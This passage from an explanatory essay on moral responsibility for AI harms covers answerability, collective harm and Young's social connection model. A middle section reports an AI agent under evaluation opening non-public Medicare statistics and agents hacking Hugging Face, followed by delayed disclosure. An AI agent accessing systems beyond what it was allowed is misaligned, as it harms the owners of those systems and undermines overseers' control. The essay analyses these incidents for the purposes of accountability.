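Kiener concludes that Carol and Dan both caused the crash. Carol could say that the vehicle would have crashed anyway because of Dan's settings, and Dan could say the same about Carol's system, but if both excuses worked, nobody would have caused the crash. Since both also had an obligation to guard against crashes, each is fully answerable.

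A small change gives a different result. Suppose that Dan's settings cause the crash, and that Carol's backup system would have malfunctioned and caused it if his settings hadn't. Her system played no part in what happened, so only Dan is answerable for the crash. (Carol would presumably still have a backup system to repair.)

In cases of joint causation, each contribution is necessary for the harm but not enough on its own. Carol's software raises a vehicle's speed when the sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan has bought fuel-efficient tyres for the vehicle that grip badly on wet surfaces. One foggy day the vehicle speeds up, the tyres slip and it crashes. Better tyres or a lower speed would have prevented the crash. Kiener thinks this is the most common kind of case with AI.

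The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that we are responsible only for the part or proportion of an outcome that we cause, so Carol and Dan would now each be responsible for only part of the crash. Kiener replies that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. If two bullets are needed to kill someone and two assassins fire one each, each assassin partly causes the whole death rather than causing half of it.

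He accepts that responsibility can vary with a person's causal contribution, but that contribution is hard to measure. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes less when the death needs both bullets. If it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired. Being answerable, however, does not come in degrees. A larger contribution can only make the duty to answer more pressing, or make it reasonable to go to that person first.

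So a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. Kiener takes this distinction from Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If Carol is fully answerable for a crash, discovering that Dan also caused it gives her no new excuse. Compensation is different, because the victim should not receive the full amount twice.

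One mathematical result about AI depends on treating responsibility as a fixed total to be divided into shares. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) model groups in which people and AI agents influence each other's actions. They require that members bear responsibility only if they helped cause the outcome, and never more than they could foresee. They also require that at least one member bear a significant share and that the shares account for the whole outcome. They prove that no scheme can meet all of these requirements once the AI agents are autonomous enough and the group contains a feedback loop that includes both people and AI.

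The threshold for autonomy is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the smallest such loop. Roughly, if autonomy is *a*, each member can foresee at most 1 − *a* of the outcome. Together, the *n* members can take on at most *n*(1 − *a*) of the responsibility, which is less than the whole once *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. For a loop of one doctor and one AI agent, the threshold is one half. The proof holds only within this model, and the 3,000 simulated groups that Tibebu and Shemtaga generated test the mathematics, not real hospitals. The proof also doesn't cover Kiener's answerability, because answerability isn't divided into shares and doesn't depend on foresight. Even if blame can't be fully divided among the doctor, the developer and the hospital, all three still owe the patient's family an answer.

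### Too many people to question

Kiener's conditions cover many people. Testers, interface designers, safety consultants, compliance officers, executives and users all have some obligation to guard against crashes, and any of them may have contributed to one. The obligation requirement keeps the list from becoming endless. Someone whose holiday photographs helped train the vehicle's cameras may also have contributed to the crash, but she probably had no obligation to guard against it.

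Even so, the list may be far too long. Kiener sees a dilemma, because making everyone answer is not feasible and picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people take responsibility voluntarily. A company or an engineer who comes forward gives others permission to direct their questions to them, so others no longer have to single anyone out. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replies that the volunteer was already answerable, and the announcement only makes it fair for others to start with that volunteer.

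People might also take responsibility together. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes a proposal by Lang and colleagues that the main parties in medical AI, who could include developers and the doctors who use their systems, should jointly assume answerability for any responsibility gaps. But those with the most to explain may be the least willing to volunteer. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, would rely less on volunteers and wants institutions to assign responsibilities in advance, according to what is fair and effective.

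Answers may not be enough. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can accept everything Kiener says about answerability and still insist that there is nobody to blame. Kiener responds that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed but missing, and that a fair system of answering might leave no need for blame, except where the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This response seems too quick because, as *Responsibility Gaps* points out, an explanation does not obviously help people who need redress. A family that has lost its income after a crash may be glad of an honest account from Carol and Dan and still be unable to pay the rent.

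### The AI agent on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating opened non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company says the agent was searching for answers and opened no personal health records. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after news that its agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI e-mailed a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breaches public, less than two weeks before a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

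Someone who believes in responsibility gaps has a reasonable argument about the breach itself, because perhaps nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that this agent would open this portal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the breach was accidental. It happened before the Hugging Face attack in July, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that security experts described it as the first of its kind.

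But somebody decided to run the evaluation, as Wood would point out, and a company that tests capable agents has reason to expect that one may access systems it shouldn't. Kwon told the hearing that in the previous week OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach, this time within 48 hours. Even if novelty was an excuse in June, it no longer was by then, because the company clearly knew that its agents could cause such breaches.

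The delay in reporting leaves no gap in responsibility. People at OpenAI knew about the breach for at least ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, without telling Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes Kwon as explaining that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC, he also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. These are ordinary human decisions. Outsiders may find it hard to know which employees made them because many people were involved, but the company can answer for them as a company.

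On Kiener's view, OpenAI must also answer for the June breach, because its evaluation led to the breach and anyone who tests such agents has an obligation to guard against unauthorised access to other people's systems. This holds even if the company could not have predicted which system would be breached. Services Australia is a harder case because its part was a failure to prevent something, and Kiener leaves aside how his causal condition applies to omissions. The agency did have a duty to protect the portal, and Kwon agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's e-mail. The government has nonetheless begun to review its own computer systems.

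The abundance problem arises here too. The people who designed the evaluation, approved it, monitored it and handled the later discovery may all have something to explain, and a 12-member parliamentary committee could hardly question them all. OpenAI made the choice for the committee by sending Kwon, who apologised on the company's behalf. This is close to the voluntary taking of responsibility that Kiener recommends. The drawback is that OpenAI had a large say in who answered, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

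The committee could ask why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, and Kwon conceded that it should have. The committee could also get promises on the public record. Kwon said that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, even before it fully understood an incident. He also said that it now monitored models in training in real time and was searching its records back to November 2025 for other breaches. Information Age reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day, and that OpenAI has informed over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. OpenAI needs its own AI models to find out what its agents did, so a committee has little choice but to rely on what the company reports.

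The committee could not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, fine it or order it to compensate anyone. Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses, but a summons is hard to enforce against someone who stays in another country. There was also no established reporting standard for judging the delay. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to devise one for its own voluntary disclosures. The government was considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would support. It was also still examining whether the breach had violated Australian law.

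*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* lists several ways the law can fail to match liability with responsibility. Sometimes no one is liable, or the wrong person is. When several actors or legal systems are involved, those responsible may escape liability. That could happen in the Medicare case, where an American company's agent opened an Australian government portal. The border was a smaller obstacle to answerability than to liability. Kwon could fly to Sydney and explain himself within four weeks of the e-mail, while nobody yet knew whether any court would have a case to hear.

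### How lay people divide the blame

Ordinary people often blame the AI system itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran a series of online experiments with British and American participants. In one, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They rated each one's blame separately from 0 to 100, giving the system an average of 78 and the user 45.

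A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI system decided for itself. The average blame ratings were as follows.

| What the AI system decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack the accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The method: the user only asked it to make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

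People blamed the user much more when she had asked for the hacking. When she hadn't, giving the AI system more autonomy made almost no difference to her blame. Even when the system chose everything, she received nearly 50 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are to blame only for what they can foresee and control. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants still judged the human to be the greater cause, even though the human was now doing what the AI had done in the original story.

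When Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm despite its distance from the hacking. They then gave the user a smaller causal role, but did not reduce the AI system's. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so a high rating for one did not require a lower rating for another. People therefore seem to treat responsibility partly as a fixed amount to be divided, at least between developers and users. If Zimmerman is right, this is a mistake, because the user's conduct had not changed.

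Earlier studies have found mixed results on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. In research on car accidents, one team found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made errors, while another found that people blamed automated drivers more. People may also judge blame and payment separately. In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine but expected developers to pay more.

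Courts cannot collect payment from an AI system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign blame when they can no longer assign it to the system. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and judge two of four cases each. The cases involved unintended harm from generative AI, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a loss of data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. They then learnt that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

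In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave some fault to the AI system. When this fault was reassigned, it often went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that had deployed the system. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Because the range is so wide, the study is better evidence that blame shifts in this way than of how often it does. Some shift is also unsurprising, since the percentages had to add up to 100 again.

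A juror who shifts even a little of the machine's fault onto the victim can cost her all of her compensation. Under the usual American rule of comparative negligence, a victim who is 1% at fault for a loss of $100,000 can still recover $99,000, but under the stricter rule of contributory negligence she recovers nothing. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a rule with this kind of sharp cut-off and gave them a calculator that showed the money at stake. These jurors rarely moved their percentages across the cut-off, and those who did gave other reasons for it. So telling jurors about the rule will probably not change their minds.

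## Does one person's small contribution matter?

In Kiener's foggy-day crash, either Carol or Dan could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Few people who contribute to AI are in that position. If one subscriber cancels or one researcher resigns, the same models will probably appear at about the same time. Such people can defend themselves with the no-difference argument, which holds that they did nothing wrong because the outcome would have been the same without them.

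### A thousand torturers and a Sunday drive

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which this argument seems plainly mistaken. Nefsky retells it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A thousand people each turn the dial on an electric shock machine up by one notch. No single notch adds enough current for the victim to feel the difference, but by the last one he is in agony. Each torturer can truthfully say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without that torturer's notch. If this excuses one torturer, it excuses all of them, which would mean that nobody wronged the victim even though they tortured him together.

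The argument is more tempting in Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a Sunday drive for pleasure in a car that burns a lot of fuel. Millions of cars together help to warm the planet, but floods and droughts will apparently be just as bad without this one drive. Sinnott-Armstrong concluded in 2005 that the driver has no obligation to forgo it.

The torturers, unlike the driver, take part in an assault. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, notes that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if it does not change the outcome. The driver doesn't violate anyone's rights so directly, and neither does someone who pays for a chatbot. So the no-difference argument could fail for the torturers and still hold for many contributors to AI.

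### A small chance of a large harm

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they need a different reply. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference* (2011) gives one using the example of a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens. The butcher orders another crate of 25 each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but about one in 25 leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. A customer who doesn't know how many others will buy has a one in 25 chance of causing this, so the expected effect of her purchase is that one more chicken is raised and killed.

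In general, suppose that every *N* acts trigger a harm of size *N* × *h*. The expected harm of each act is then

(1/*N*) × *N* × *h* = *h*,

which is also the average harm per act. Because *N* cancels out, the customer doesn't need to know how rare the trigger is. She should not buy the chicken if *h* is greater than the benefit to her.

Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total sales, not on being the 25th to buy. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken today, each of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. If 67 people buy one, none of them could have prevented an order, because 66 sales would also have led to two. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25, and for someone without special information the chance of that is still 1 in 25. Kagan accepts that special information can change the answer.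 A customer who knew for certain that 66 other people would buy a chicken today would not cause any extra suffering by buying the 67th.

### When the chance is much smaller

Budolfson thinks buyers often do have relevant information. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and gets rid of the rest. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. One more sale could therefore lead to 5,000 extra T-shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people bought one that month. For Kagan's result to hold, the chance of this would have to be about 1 in 5,000, but Richard's past sales show it is far smaller. If it were 1 in 10 million, the expected effect of buying a T-shirt would be 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or one two-thousandth of a T-shirt.

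The expected harm is *p* × *N* × *h*, where *p* is the chance of triggering the larger harm. This product equals *h* only if *p* is 1/*N*. Budolfson argues that slack in real supply chains makes *p* far smaller than 1/*N*. For example, wholesalers and supermarkets can sell out-of-date meat for dog food, so one customer's decision rarely affects the farm.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves the thresholds further apart without removing them, and that a rarer trigger will usually set off a larger change. Ranchers may raise the same number of cattle next year whatever happens to the price, but some could eventually leave the business if profits fall. A buyer may also know that a system has slack without knowing where its thresholds are. And even if buying a chicken has an expected effect of only a hundredth of a chicken, the purchase would be wrong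 if one chicken's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of eating a hundred chickens.

Hedden seems right that slack alone does not defeat Kagan's argument. But he and Budolfson agree that the answer depends on what a person knows about the particular system, so she cannot assume that her expected harm equals the average.

Even if the chance is large enough, the argument may imply that too many acts are wrong. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares two drivers. Ms. Lavish travels constantly, heats an indoor pool and takes her SUV out most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One drive by each could produce the same emissions and enjoyment, so if expected harm makes Lavish's drive wrong, it makes Green's wrong too, which seems much too strict. Judging AI use one request at a time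 would raise the same difficulty.

### When no single step seems to matter

Expected harm cannot explain why an act matters if the act has no chance of making things worse, as seems true of each torturer's act. Kagan denies that such cases are possible. Suppose we ask the victim at every setting whether he is in pain. He answers no at the first setting and yes at the last, so his answer must change somewhere. Kagan argues that the notch where it changes must have made a difference the victim could feel.

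The dispute resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, but if we keep taking grains, eventually no heap is left. Gunnemyr (2024) says in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion was wrong. Gunnemyr thinks our best theories of vagueness imply that every case of this kind has a threshold.

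Hedden is less sure. He accepts that a series of outcomes cannot get worse overall if each is exactly as good as the one before. But two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, as might be true of two very different careers. A series of steps between such outcomes could lead from a good outcome to a bad one even though no single step made things worse. Hedden thinks consequentialists can still forbid the steps, but only with a more elaborate theory of decision than Kagan's.

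Some of AI's effects could work like this. If a flood of AI-written articles gradually made people less willing to trust the news, it might be impossible to find one article that left anyone worse off.

### Taking part in a joint project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that a person can be accountable for what a group does without making a difference to the outcome. On his account, as Nefsky describes it, people take part in a collective action when they intend to do their part in a joint project. Someone filling a bucket with water is helping to build a sandcastle if she means to use the water for it, but not if she plans to pour it over a friend's head. Everyone who takes part is an "inclusive author" of what the group does and is accountable for the results. Each torturer is therefore accountable for the victim's agony if he meant to contribute to the torture.

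A person can be accountable in Kutz's sense without having done wrong. Suppose two friends have a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks from the car, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The friend at the car did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks he still owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic was his too. He owes more than he would if nobody had been at fault, but less than the friend who spread the blanket.

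This explains what people owe afterward better than it explains why they should refuse to take part. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, shows the problem with another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart that will supply ten thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man about one extra drop. Someone who thinks her pint is useless won't be persuaded by hearing that she would be "doing her part", because she doubts that adding it would help the project at all. If doing her part only means expressing support, she could do that without giving up her water, for example by holding up a banner.

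Nefsky concludes that we need to show how an act can help bring about an outcome even if it does not make the difference by itself. Katz makes a similar argument about consumers. He finds it hard to see buying from a company as joining in its wrongdoing, but thinks a purchase can still contribute causally to the harm even when the many other purchases would have been enough to cause it.

### Four contributors to AI

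The first example is a woman who pays a monthly fee for a chatbot. Budolfson doubts that buying a chicken benefits the farm, since the effect of one sale is likely to disappear before it reaches the farm. The woman's fee goes straight to the developer, so it adds to the company's income, but it may not change what the company does. Suppose the company orders more computers for every 10,000 new subscribers. If that is all she knows, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of prompting an order large enough for 10,000 people, and Kagan's reasoning applies. If she knows that the company has already bought far more computers than its subscribers need, she is more like one of Richard's customers.

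Kagan's formula also needs a value for *h*, and people disagree about whether AI does more harm than good. If it does more good, the same calculation gives her a reason to subscribe. On Kutz's account, she hardly participates in building the next model, because she only wants help with her letters.

Another woman wrote about gardening on a website years ago, and a developer later trained a model on her posts. She did not intend to help train anything, so she is not a participant on Kutz's account. If she had no reason to expect this use, she had no reason to expect harm from it, and the model would very probably have been much the same without her posts. But Nefsky also discusses a broader account, by Wieland and van Oeveren, that requires no particular intention. On their view, someone takes part in causing a harm if she adds to whatever produces it and enough other people do too. That could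 make almost everyone who has posted on the internet a participant in the harms of AI, which seems too broad to help people decide what to do. A writer who knowingly sells her archive to a developer, by contrast, can decide whether to support the developer's project.

A small shareholder who buys on the stock market pays the previous owner of the shares, not the company, so her purchase is unlikely to affect the company's plans. She may have a vote at the annual meeting, where there is a real threshold for passing a motion, but Budolfson points out that the chance of casting the deciding vote in a large election becomes almost infinitesimal if one side has a reliable lead. A fund with several per cent of the votes is more likely to make a difference, as is an investor who finances a training run. That investor also meets Kutz's condition if she invests so that the company can build the model,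 but someone whose pension fund bought the shares without her knowledge does not.

Kutz's account fits a laboratory researcher best. She intends to do her part in building the model and can afterward say "we built it". If her colleagues release it carelessly and it causes harm she could not have expected, she is like the friend at the car. If she expected the harm and kept working, her position is much worse. She also has a better chance of making a difference than the other three, because a small team has less slack than a market with millions of customers. She might solve a problem that has held up a training run, or notice a danger everyone else has missed. Her expected effect could therefore be large, and either good or bad depending on her work.

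### "Someone else would do my job"

The researcher may reply that if she resigned, the company would hire someone just as good. Nefsky reports that Budolfson makes a similar point about driving. If one car trip pushes emissions past a dangerous threshold, somebody else's trip would otherwise have done so an imperceptible moment later. If the researcher would be replaced, her effect is only the difference between her work and her replacement's. That difference could be small, but it could matter a great deal if the company would need a year to find someone, or if the replacement would be less careful. In the second case, her resignation might make things worse.

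*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) supports the reply in the extreme case where everyone else is certain to bring about the harm whatever I do. There is then no point in refusing alone, and the fault lies with them. But a researcher can rarely be certain of this, since some colleagues may be waiting for others to object first. The reply also cannot be true of all researchers at once, because a company that can replace one expert in a few months would struggle to replace several hundred who left together.

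A researcher is still responsible for what she has done, even if someone else would have taken her job. In one of Kiener's cases, Dan has to answer for a crash even though Carol's backup system would have caused it anyway. The person who would have replaced the researcher is like that backup system, because he played no part in building the model that she helped build.

### The letter from AI companies' employees

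On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

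The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August.

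*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count of signatories by company. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, they made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter's request. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to control the pace of AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

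A signature is also a small contribution. Nefsky notes that a petition with very many names might change a government's decision even if one more name would not. Most of the signatories' names probably made no difference individually, although Amodei's presumably had more influence. On Kutz's account, they all took part in a joint attempt to prevent harm.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a different problem, which the companies themselves face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all cooperated. A torturer's single notch seems to change nothing, whereas a leading developer would change a good deal if it stopped training models, but it fears that its rivals would overtake it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that nobody was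 willing to stop alone, so a slowdown had to be coordinated.

The signatories did not even promise to stop work if others did, so their request is weaker than the conditional commitments that Goodin recommends. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, criticised them for playing down the danger. He also doubted that security measures would achieve much once AI systems could rapidly improve themselves. In thezvi's view, the cautious wording was a reasonable compromise to get so many signatures, because people could support the preparations without agreeing on how large the risk was or whether to slow down now.

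A company can act alone despite competitive pressure. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach, and that Sam Altman said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. A pause by one company may not last long if its rivals carry on.

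## How should shared responsibility be divided?

A frontier developer, one of its engineers and a paying user of its chatbot may all have a duty to make AI's effects fairer, but few people would ask the same of each. The best-known account of how to divide such a duty is Iris Marion Young's, which she developed by thinking about the clothing industry.

### Young's social connection model

Young started from the campaign against sweatshops. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), the campaigners recognised that shoppers felt responsible for the working conditions of distant garment workers, even though they did nothing morally wrong by buying clothes. Under what Young calls the liability model, we look for whoever is to blame for a particular harm. This works for a factory owner who locks the fire exits, but it cannot explain why a shopper should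 feel responsible for a stranger's working hours.

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim retell Young's story of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a property developer bought the building. She can't afford to live near her job, so she finds a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness. Everyone she dealt with may have treated her decently and obeyed the law. Her situation is a structural injustice because it results from the way rents, wages, transport and deposits combine.

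Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, lists five ways in which her "social connection model" differs from liability. Someone applying the model does not single out culprits, and evaluates background conditions that are usually taken for granted, such as large deposits. The main aim is to change the process in future. Everyone who contributes to the process shares the responsibility, and they can discharge it only by acting together. Young meant the model to supplement liability, so an owner who locks the exits is still liable.

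Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, reduces the model to two principles. The first is that a person shares a duty to challenge an unjust process if and only if she takes part in it. The second is that what she should do depends roughly on four features of her position in the process. Power is her capacity to change the process, and privilege is what she gains from it. Interest belongs mainly to the people the process harms, who have the most reason to want it changed. Collective ability comes from belonging to a group, such as a union, that can already act together.

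Young leaves people a good deal of choice about how to act. She compares their duty to a parent's. In Gunnemyr's example, a parent must make sure her children learn to swim, but she can largely decide how and when.

### Five parties to a closed call centre

Suppose a frontier developer sells a model that can answer phone calls. A bank buys it and closes a call centre in a town with few other employers. The bank's customers get quicker answers, and the regulator finds that everyone has obeyed the law. Losing a job is not in itself an injustice, but on Young's account it becomes part of a structural injustice if the training, benefits and housing systems leave a large group of people without the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain.

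| Party | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability | A suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | High: designs the model and sets the terms of sale | High: earns money from the calls | Low, apart from its reputation | High: can agree standards with a few rivals | Warn early about which jobs new models can do, and help pay for retraining |
| National regulator | High at home, but low over the model's design | Low | Mostly its legal duty | High: can bring ministries, companies and unions together | Propose rules on notice and retraining |
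| Business customer (the bank) | High over its own staff | High: saves on wages | Low | Medium: belongs to a trade association | Offer staff other work before closing the centre |
| Ordinary user | Very low alone | Low: gets quicker answers | Mixed: her own job may be next | Low, unless she joins a campaign | Support better protection for workers |
| Displaced worker | Very low | None | Very high | Medium with a union, otherwise low | Explain what happened and what would help |

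Young offers the four features only as guidance, and they do not add up to a score. The displaced worker has the least power and the greatest interest, which suggests that her knowledge should guide the changes while others pay for them. People can also disagree about the table. Someone who thinks the bank had no realistic alternative, because cheaper rivals would have taken its customers, will assign part of its task to the regulator, which can bind all the banks at once.

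### Must victims act too?

Young gives the displaced worker a task because, she argues, people who suffer an injustice usually know most about it. Outsiders who try to help without them may cause new harm or push for the wrong reform. The philosopher Carol Gould objects that this comes close to blaming victims, and Young strengthens the objection by saying that an interest in change increases a person's responsibility.

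Young replies that she is not blaming anyone, although people who do nothing may deserve criticism. Gunnemyr finds this reply inadequate. Garment workers in Cambodia have won somewhat better conditions, mainly through a union campaign, but many others would lose their jobs if they joined a union. Some people in debt bondage live behind locked doors and risk serious injury if they refuse to work. Criticising them for not challenging the system would be as misplaced as blaming them.

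He suggests two changes. First, people without a reasonable chance to act have no duty to do so, an idea he takes from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. Second, for everyone else, the duty is a strong reason to act, but other duties can outweigh it. If a worker could safely join a union herself but her family would go hungry as a result, she has a reason to join but a stronger reason not to.

However, freeing victims from responsibility can also reduce their influence. If the call-centre worker has no responsibility for how banks introduce AI, the bank has an excuse to exclude her from the decisions. She should therefore have a right to be heard whether or not she has a duty to speak, and any duty should be light.

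### Biased algorithms and hidden labour

In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) argue that much of the bias in AI comes from injustice in society, although most attempts to make AI fair treat bias as a fault in an algorithm that engineers should correct. In the United States, for example, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are about equally severe, but research on cystic fibrosis receives 3.4 times as much money per patient. Engineers who build medical AI depend on existing research and data, so they may neglect sickle cell patients even if their code is unbiased.

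Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone in society shares responsibility for AI bias, because people sustain the unjust structure by using AI services and letting others make the decisions. To divide the work, they use Young's four features and Robin Zheng's suggestion that people start from their social roles, such as teacher, employee or citizen. Their recommendations cover each stage of building a medical AI system, from choosing the problem to monitoring the results.

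One of their examples shows how much a small team can do. Doctors' standard measures of knee arthritis leave much of the extra pain that poorer and Black patients report unexplained. Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a system to predict pain from X-rays, using patients' own reports instead of doctors' diagnoses. Its predictions accounted for far more of the difference, so the X-rays contained physical signs that the standard measures, developed decades ago mostly from white British patients, had missed. Pierson's team could choose the data but could not make hospitals use the result.

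Himmelreich and Lim argue that responsibility for putting such injustices right doesn't require blame, so people can be responsible even if nobody meant any harm. They also object to giving the job to everyone together, because in practice it then falls to the state, which overlooks how much technology companies and billionaires shape AI.

Himmelreich and Lim describe a hospital algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Himmelreich and Lim say that responsibility for such injustices is unequal, because some people contributed more to them or have more power to put them right. Some people may also be to blame, but the algorithm's designers, for example, may be blameless and still have to correct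 it.

Buddeberg argues that the poorly paid workers who prepare training data are in much the same position as the sweatshop workers in Young's original case, except that AI companies deliberately hide the labour. Data workers often have very long hours and short contracts, and their employers can easily replace them with workers in another country. Buddeberg follows *Feeding the Machine* in hoping for international unions, supported by the public and by stricter laws. She admits that the prospects are poor, since governments have weakened even laws on better-known abuses in supply chains. But she thinks the duty to resist injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, and that resistance at least keeps people aware of the problem.

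Buddeberg's main addition is to combine Young's account with that of Apel, who held that everyone is co-responsible for finding and discussing common problems. Young explains why users, companies and data workers should try to change an unjust process. Apel adds a duty to examine the standards they use to judge it. For instance, the European Union's AI Act is meant to both protect fundamental rights and promote innovation, and Buddeberg thinks citizens should discuss when each should take priority. She thinks they should also discuss what they do not want at all, such as AI systems with their own rights and responsibilities. This broadens Young's duty but makes it no easier to divide, because a duty to take part in discussion does not determine who must give up time or money.

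### Do individuals and experts have to steer AI?

Even if everyone shares a duty to steer AI in a good direction, it might require almost nothing of most people. Writers on climate change have worked out five principles for dividing a similar duty: effectiveness, ability, desert, equality and need.

If responsibility is divided by effectiveness, most of the work should go to large companies, international bodies and powerful governments. Dividing it by ability usually gives the same result, but ability also limits what duties people can have, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Abilities can change, so if there is good reason for more people to help steer AI, schools, companies and governments may have a duty to teach them what they need to know. Desert normally concerns what people have already done, but applied to AI's future, it could mean that those now creating risks,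 or profiting from them, should do more to control those risks.

Equality and need give less obvious results. Dividing responsibility equally would ignore how little most people know about AI or can do about it, but sharing it more widely might lead to a fairer distribution of AI's benefits and risks. In climate policy, need often reduces a country's burden, so a poor country does not have to cut its emissions as much as a rich one. The same rule could backfire with AI. Responsibility usually brings influence, so giving less of it to people who are especially vulnerable to AI's effects might also take away their say. It would be better to help them with the costs of taking part.

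Under most of these principles, AI experts have a larger duty because they understand the systems better than other people and some of them advise governments. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists should weigh the foreseeable consequences of being wrong before they make a claim. By the same reasoning, an expert who tells a minister that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon needs much stronger evidence than one who says that it writes poor poetry.

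Harm can also come from a system that works as its makers intended. A recommendation algorithm keeps people on a website by showing them more of what they already like, which may reduce their exposure to opposing views. An engineer who knows of such a risk and goes ahead without good reason is reckless. She is negligent if she never considers a risk that a reasonable engineer would have considered. But she rarely decides how the company makes its money, so her main duty is to look for such effects and report them. Her managers have a duty to act on the report.

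### Taking part is neither necessary nor enough

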